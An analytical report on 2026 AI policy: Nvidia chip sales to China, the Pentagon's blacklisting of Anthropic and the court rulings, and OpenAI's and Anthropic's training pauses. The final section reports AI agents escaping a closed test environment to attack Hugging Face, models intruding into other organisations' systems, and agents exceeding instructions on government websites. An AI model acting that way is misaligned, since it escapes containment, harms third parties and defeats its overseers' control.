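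| H200s that several large internet companies had received | about 10,000 each | one unnamed person |
| Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Nvidia |

If "several" means five, those companies had received about 50,000 H200s, a twelfth of the number in Hong Kong. Nvidia's $2.4 billion is also small compared with Huang's estimate that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, or $12.5 billion a quarter.

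Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government allowed. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. But the government wanted companies to use Chinese processors where they could, and worried about depending on the United States. It was also reportedly concerned that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they pass through American territory. The chips take that route so that the US government can collect its 25%. Trump's demand for that payment therefore gave the Chinese government another reason to keep them out.

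Trump's approval had some effect, even though each H200 sale also needed Beijing's consent. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. The approval also left hundreds of thousands of chips close to the mainland, and Beijing could admit them if it changed its mind.

Chinese technology companies can also use AI chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Miller cites estimates that these data centres, many of them in Malaysia, provide a fifth of the computing power the companies use for AI, and that the share could reach a third in 2027. Lutnick was among the officials who resisted ending this access. Allowing it probably helped Chinese AI more than approving the H200 did, but Biden's rules had not clearly prohibited it either, so the decision is harder to attribute to Trump.

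### Huang's brief absence from Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of several affairs, including one with Alice Huang. She is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. American officials have accused her of ties to Chinese intelligence, and investigators are examining whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang told senators he didn't believe he had given her sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

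He was out of office for less than two weeks, but policy changed quickly in that time. On 15 November BIS announced a rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres. The rule also requires licences to export such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Two days later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and was setting up a board committee on national security.

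Both changes have likely causes other than Huang's resignation, though they look like evidence that he had been holding back a stricter policy. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have started writing it well before he resigned. Nvidia didn't explain why it had stopped the shipments, but The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries.

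The rule does reveal a disagreement among Trump's officials. BIS (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that departments were split. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had defended chip sales to China in 2025, so at least one official who had favoured sales was willing to close off another route to the chips.

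The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. A year of Hopper sales at the October rate would bring in less than $10 billion. If the forecast is roughly right, the rule will take away far more computing power from Chinese companies than the H200 approval gave them. Nvidia expects no loss of total revenue, because other customers are waiting for its chips.

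Trump had a clearer influence on Huang's reinstatement. On 17 November Nvidia's chair said the board did not intend to reinstate him. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump publicly urged the board to reconsider and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the directors. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to bring Huang back, citing advice from senior levels of government that he posed no security risk. Trump said he had "convinced" the directors, but they were also under pressure from a falling share price and many technology executives.

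Trump's accounts of such conversations need checking. He said he had discussed Huang with Xi at a summit that month, hours after Bessent said the subject had not come up, according to The Korea Times' *Trump calls for Nvidia's Huang to be given 'second chance'* (2026). More evidence may come from Congress, where the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, and Warren is trying to pass the chip limits that failed in 2025.

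## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, wanted the right to use the company's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow two of them: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human decision. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A court in California has since struck down most of these penalties, but one in Washington has upheld the Pentagon's own ban.

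Much of the evidence comes from emails and sworn statements that the two sides gave the courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on them for her account of the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded the two disputed uses. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

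In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance because AI allowed kinds of monitoring that existing law didn't address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. Better models could eventually resolve his objection to autonomous warfare but would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

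On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use". Amodei was then negotiating with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Amodei's illness in December had helped delay the talks. If he had stayed well, they might have agreed on a contract before Hegseth's order, but the Pentagon had been asking for the same wording for months.

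### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also threatened to do almost the opposite, by declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits.

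On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

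Officials wrote the justification after Hegseth announced his decision. Michael finished a four-page memo on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The same day, The Information published a leaked memo in which Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. The leak may have contributed to the failure of the talks, but Hegseth had already announced that his decision was final.

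### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | Lin's court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or subvert a national security system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
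| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the penalties | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation illegal | 25 September: designation legal, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | yes | no |

Lin's (2026) March injunction blocked Trump's order to the civilian agencies but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and use other suppliers. The ruling took effect after seven days, about five weeks after Trump's order, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said the administration was reportedly complying. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of having a court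 manage the military's AI supply during a war. The United States had been fighting Iran since 28 February.

The main rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. Lin found that Anthropic was not an adversary intent on sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that a supplier could "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

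The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Nobody had recorded concern about a supply-chain risk before the dispute reached the press, the penalties came a day after Amodei's statement, and Michael's memo complained of Anthropic's hostility "through the press". The D.C. Circuit concluded that the government acted because of the refusal itself. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public warnings about AI for years and had kept negotiating after the company published more.

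The timing supports part of each account. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement, so the statement can't have prompted the threat, although earlier interviews and news reports might have. He tied the threat to the contract, which suggests he would not have carried it out if Amodei had accepted. But a disagreement over a contract doesn't explain why he tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Amodei's refusal probably caused the break, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

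### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The government holds that elected leaders and their appointees, not companies, should decide how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander under attack could not wait for a company to answer the phone, but Michael testified that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

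Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's right to make military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei wrote to Michael that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behaved and where they failed. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the penalties that the company had no objection.

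Refusing to sell something is different from controlling how the buyer fights. A manufacturer that makes only unarmed trucks can't veto a war, because the army can buy armed ones elsewhere. The government's argument is much stronger if the military already depends on a product that its supplier can alter or switch off. Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could alter or switch off Claude during an operation. But Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and government lawyers then argued that it might tamper with a future version. The D.C. Circuit considered that fear reasonable. The Pentagon reduces the danger by testing each new version before using it, but hidden behaviour in an AI model can be hard to find.

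The government's case also depends on the law being an adequate limit. If Amodei is right that surveillance law is out of date, Congress could change it, but that might take years. Until then, either the Pentagon or its suppliers must judge which lawful uses are acceptable. The Pentagon is more accountable to voters, but it has a direct interest in fewer limits.

### What other companies accepted

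OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is the best evidence of what another chief executive would have done. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, reached the deal the same day Trump and Hegseth punished Anthropic. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use", so Google and xAI presumably had not insisted on limits he considered unacceptable.

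OpenAI nevertheless says its limits are much like Anthropic's. In July it published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, or "high-stakes automated decisions". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes these terms, along with OpenAI's view that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone".

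These limits can be reconciled with Hegseth's rule in two ways. The contracts may forbid only what the law already forbids, in which case OpenAI made the concession that Anthropic refused to make. Or the Pentagon may have granted OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, which would suggest that the dispute had become more about Anthropic than about the limits. The exact wording matters because a ban on unlawful surveillance, for example, would still allow the lawful kinds that worried Amodei. His description of OpenAI's safeguards as theatre is weak evidence, because he was a competitor writing within hours of losing the business.

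Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get these terms. Hegseth said on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He was trying to put pressure on Amodei and may have exaggerated, but if he was right, OpenAI asked for its limits only after the dispute had become a crisis. Altman then had a reason to show his staff that he was not simply accepting what Amodei had refused, and employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The Pentagon also had reason to be flexible because it was about to lose its main supplier of AI for classified work.

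### What the military could still do

The military lost little from the refusal in the short term. The Pentagon continued to use Claude in the war against Iran, according to a *Washington Post* article listed in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials expected to move all classified work to other models by October. On that schedule, the switch would take about seven months, and the military would still have Claude in the meantime.

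As with holding back a dangerous model, one company's refusal keeps the technology from the Pentagon only if the other suppliers refuse too. After February, those suppliers also knew what Hegseth had done to Anthropic, the first company to refuse.

The military's agreements with the other suppliers now determine whether it can use AI for the two disputed purposes. If OpenAI's limits mean what they appear to mean and Google's and xAI's contracts have none, the Pentagon can choose a different model for those tasks. In that case, Anthropic's refusal would have stopped the military from using Claude for them, but not from using AI.

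### Would another chief executive have refused?

Amodei could decide whether to accept the contract. Anthropic's board, which a trust helps choose, could have overruled his refusal but did not. Amodei could instead have accepted Hegseth's wording, sought a compromise like OpenAI's, or withdrawn Claude from military work before the deadline. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. The designation was far more dangerous. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

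Amodei's refusal was unusual among the heads of the leading AI companies. But if he had left Anthropic in 2025, the board would probably have replaced him with someone who shared the views of the company's founders rather than someone like Altman. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Another of those founders would probably have refused too. The refusal therefore depended more on which company held the contract than on who was running it in February 2026, though Amodei had done a great deal to make Anthropic a company that would refuse.

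His personal influence is clearer in how he refused. A more discreet chief executive could have rejected the terms without a public statement, and might not have written an angry memo to a large staff. Such restraint could have prevented the harshest penalties if Lin is right about the government's motives, but it would have made little difference if the D.C. Circuit is right.

Amodei's choice has lasted in the sense that Anthropic still has its two limits and no longer supplies Claude for military operations. The company has withstood the consequences so far. It went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin had already warned against treating Anthropic's growth as proof that the designation was harmless, because the company grew while her injunction protected it.

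### Hegseth's designation and Trump's order

As defence secretary, Hegseth could exclude a risky supplier if he followed the steps in the two laws, such as consulting officials, considering milder measures and telling Congress. He had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. His simplest alternative was to end the contract. Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

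Another defence secretary appointed by Trump would probably also have demanded "all lawful uses", because Trump strongly supported the demand. The designation is easier to attribute to Hegseth. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits during his first year in office without calling them a security risk, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Several former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They chose to get involved, so they may not be typical of people who have run the armed forces, but their brief shows that experienced defence leaders could disagree with Hegseth.

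Cancelling the contract would have been enough to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems. The designation also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and it showed other companies what could happen if they refused the Pentagon. The designation's effects on the Pentagon may outlast the legal dispute, because staff who have rebuilt their systems around other models have little reason to switch back.

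Trump's main contribution was to extend the ban to the whole government. Hegseth had threatened this, but neither designation gave him power over civilian agencies. Trump could have left the dispute to the Pentagon. After he extended the ban, the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began dropping Claude, some within hours, though they had no complaint of their own that would explain this. It is hard to say whether another Republican president would have done the same, since nobody has shown that Trump's advisers or rivals were calling for a government-wide ban.

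Trump's order had a large effect, but Lin's injunction blocked it within weeks. By then Anthropic had developed Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and repairing security flaws. On 17 April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Mythos. Because officials wanted Mythos, the administration might have relaxed the order even without a court ruling.

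### What Judge Lin could change

Lin had authority over the designation under § 3252, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and the agencies that carried out Trump's order. Only the D.C. Circuit could review the designation under the other law. Lin could have denied the injunction, or sent the designation back to Hegseth to correct without cancelling it. In August she instead made her injunction permanent. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

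Federal courts generally assign cases at random, so another judge in Lin's district could have heard the case. Nearly all the active judges there are Democratic appointees. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit's majority. Their different backgrounds may help explain why they drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives from much the same record. But Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, sided with Anthropic on the meaning of the law, and even the majority accepted Lin's reading of § 3252. Most judges in Lin's position would probably have struck down the designation under that section, but fewer might have found illegal retaliation.

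Without Lin's injunction, Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban could have remained in force for months. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the penalties, and some contractors had begun looking for alternatives. Lin's ruling protected this business and kept Claude available to civilian agencies, but it did not help Anthropic at the Pentagon. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that, a week after the August judgment, Michael announced that the Pentagon still designated the company a supply chain risk. A higher court could also reverse her ruling, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

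### The Pentagon's position since September

The D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthened the Pentagon's position. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war. He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions during the negotiations.

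Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

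Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude. The D.C. Circuit's decision could matter more to other suppliers. According to National Law Review, the court's reasoning would let the government designate a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. When Amodei refused in February, no court had ruled that Hegseth could lawfully carry out his threat. Unless the full court reverses the decision, the next chief executive who wants to refuse the Pentagon will have to consider that ruling, whatever their convictions.

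## Decisions to slow down at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Only Anthropic faced Pete Hegseth's ultimatum, so nobody saw how another company would have answered. The events of July 2026 allow a better comparison, because several AI companies disclosed within weeks that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic later slowed parts of their work, at different times and by different amounts.

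The most serious break-in happened in mid-July, when agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment during a test by the company, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the agents had identified Hugging Face as a source of models and data for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In late July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had intruded into three organisations' systems during tests, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Meta also disclosed an incident. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models in the Anthropic and Meta incidents already had internet access, sometimes by mistake.

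### What each company held back

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The table lists this and the later steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview | February to June, by Amodei's count | the model's hacking ability |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, its next major model | until stricter safeguards are ready | possible "critical" hacking ability |
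| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | two weeks, and longer for some large runs | to secure its training systems and improve monitoring |
| September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | open-ended | safety that "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | until it has more safeguards | safety and security work, after agents misbehaved on government websites |
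| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in pretraining its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January | to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones | 14 days each time | to let people study the model first |
| 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | until it can flag misuse better | misuse |

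Sam Altman and Dario Amodei announced or defended most of these steps. Both wrote about what "we" had decided, so it is unclear who proposed each one or whether anyone objected.

OpenAI explained its August decisions in stages. It first announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House, though it didn't have to. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause, which was already over. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it later reported that it had restarted a large paused run on 28 August. It was also building a system that would use 20% more computing power and alert people within 30 minutes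 of suspicious behaviour by a model.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites, and within hours it halted training of its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that OpenAI expected it would need to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

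Anthropic's delay in November covered only pretraining, and smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers.

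### How Amodei came to call for a slower pace

Amodei worried about these dangers long before the break-ins. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, even though he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and rivals were about to launch models. After nearly a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. That summer he told an interviewer that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI became more powerful (Big Technology, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025).

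For most of this time, Amodei did not ask the industry to slow down. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a report on AI that helps build its own successors. The Council on Foreign Relations considered the report more important than the company's quarrels with the government that month. On 10 June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wanted the government to require tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic said in June that it would slow down if every rival did the same.

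Pressure then came from inside and outside the AI industry. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the letter asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* reports that in August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, urging them to keep their word and stop. When Jacob Coxon resigned from his job in AI, his post about the dangers reached people far outside the field, including the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers.

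On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that slowing progress enough to gain even a year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Three months earlier he had called for tests rather than a slowdown.

The order of events suggests that the summer's events changed Amodei's demands more than his beliefs, but it doesn't show which event mattered most. Coxon's resignation drew more public attention to the subject, but there is no evidence that it persuaded Amodei, who had been issuing similar warnings for more than a year. The employees' letter may have influenced him more directly, because a chief executive who needs scarce researchers has to take their views seriously.

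### How others responded

Altman answered quickly, writing on 14 September that AI must always serve people. He warned that progress could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI, or if one person or company gained too much power. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), which reports this post, he repeated the point about human control at the UN Security Council that month.

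According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, Donald Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, also criticized it. The podcast's speakers discussed whether companies' legal liability for faulty products would provide enough protection, and how much an eighteen-month pause would set back medical progress. They said two Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, were continuing their work.

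Google, which owns Demis Hassabis's DeepMind, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Zuckerberg's Meta also seemed to be going faster. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with OpenAI in August, but a headline is weak evidence of how Meta trained its models.

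In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's delay and asked Congress for a law. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI could become relative to people. They wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they also said the September pause had a "real competitive cost".

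OpenAI's thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass a common limit until they could monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but consider other proposals better, partly because a company could find ways around the measure.

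By the end of November, Altman and Amodei, who led rival companies, had both asked for limits on the whole AI industry. Each had an interest in the form those limits took. Altman preferred thresholds, while Amodei wanted a waiting period that Anthropic had already begun testing.

### One shock and several reactions

OpenAI and Anthropic were in similar circumstances, which suggests a common cause for their decisions. Both had disclosed break-ins by their own models, had staff who wanted a slower pace, and were preparing to sell shares to the public. Their models were also improving fast. In early November METR reported that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mainly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed the most important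 data from the public version. Any chief executive who saw such results internally had reason to worry, regardless of temperament.

OpenAI would probably have made the same decision in August under another chief executive. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Executives could have disputed the test results or rewritten the framework, but they would have had to do so a few weeks after the most embarrassing security failure in the company's history. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the incident and the Astra results together made the work more urgent.

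Altman had more discretion over the length of the pauses. He said in August that the whole field needed common standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A bolder executive might have restarted the largest runs after the first two weeks. Altman also answered to a board that by November included the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Speaking for himself, Christiano said publicly that there was a "reasonable chance" of an AI disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. Any chief executive would have found it harder to dismiss the danger with such a director on the board.

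In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, so Amodei had a freer choice and could have started pretraining in November without breaking any rule. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard than it had met so far. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems that summer, but if Amodei's account is accurate, those break-ins did not prompt the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped in response to particular incidents or to a model that seemed to have reached a published limit.

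Amodei's plausible replacement is again another Anthropic founder, who might well have ordered a similar delay. Amodei's 2025 decision on Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it more believable that he cared about the stated reason, since he accepted a commercial risk then without being forced to by a public scandal. But Anthropic had a policy at the time that required certain safeguards, so even that decision was not purely personal.

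Google's releases are only limited evidence that a company could ignore the summer's events if its leaders wished. Anthropic also released models that autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It delayed the training of a future model, and Google's release dates don't show whether Google delayed any training. Google also faced different pressures. ABC News did not name it among the companies that had disclosed an autonomous hack, and it had no upcoming share sale.

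A purely structural explanation fits Meta less well, because Meta had also disclosed a hack. If Meta did speed up, the shock alone was not enough to make a company slow down. Zuckerberg's control of the votes could then plausibly explain the difference, but so could Meta's position behind the leaders, which gave it more to gain from catching up.

In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing national security. Officials could therefore limit a model's use within days, but the companies themselves decided to delay training in August, September and November.

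### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later Amodei announced the delay, and the shares closed up 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A sceptic could conclude from the rise that the delay was meant as advertising.

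Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this case most fully. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and Anthropic alone will judge when its safety work is good enough to start the run. The products that bring in revenue came out on time. The waiting rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which projects qualify.

The same article contains good evidence against the simplest version of the accusation. Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, writing that it had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining by more than a month to protect the model from theft. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. Amodei also drew attention to the delay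 only after the company had collected the money.

The date of the prospectus shows that Anthropic had already chosen to wait by 5 November, when METR published its finding about faster progress. Public reaction to that finding therefore can't have caused the delay, though Anthropic's managers may have known much of the finding beforehand.

The rise in the share price is weak evidence of why Amodei acted. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Investors may also have liked the essay because they thought the delay would cost little. Neither explanation shows what Amodei expected when he made the decision weeks earlier.

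Slowing down for safety can also serve a company's commercial interests. Amodei says Anthropic's safety practices have attracted many employees, and customers who fear misuse may prefer a careful supplier. A delay that protects the model's weights also protects the company's most valuable property. The transfer of engineers is better evidence of a serious safety motive than the essay, because it takes skilled people off work that would make the next model more profitable.

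One reader of StanislavKrym's post raised a different suspicion, that Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying because it had just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, which could allow an outside check, but only if Anthropic shows them the relevant plans.

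Brivael Le Pogam, a critic of the proposed law who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules written for rich frontier companies would let those companies keep out newcomers and would give too much power to whichever regulator controlled the off switch. His argument is a reason to look closely at the details of a law, but it doesn't explain the training delay, which didn't restrict any competitor.

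### Why six weeks may gain only a few days

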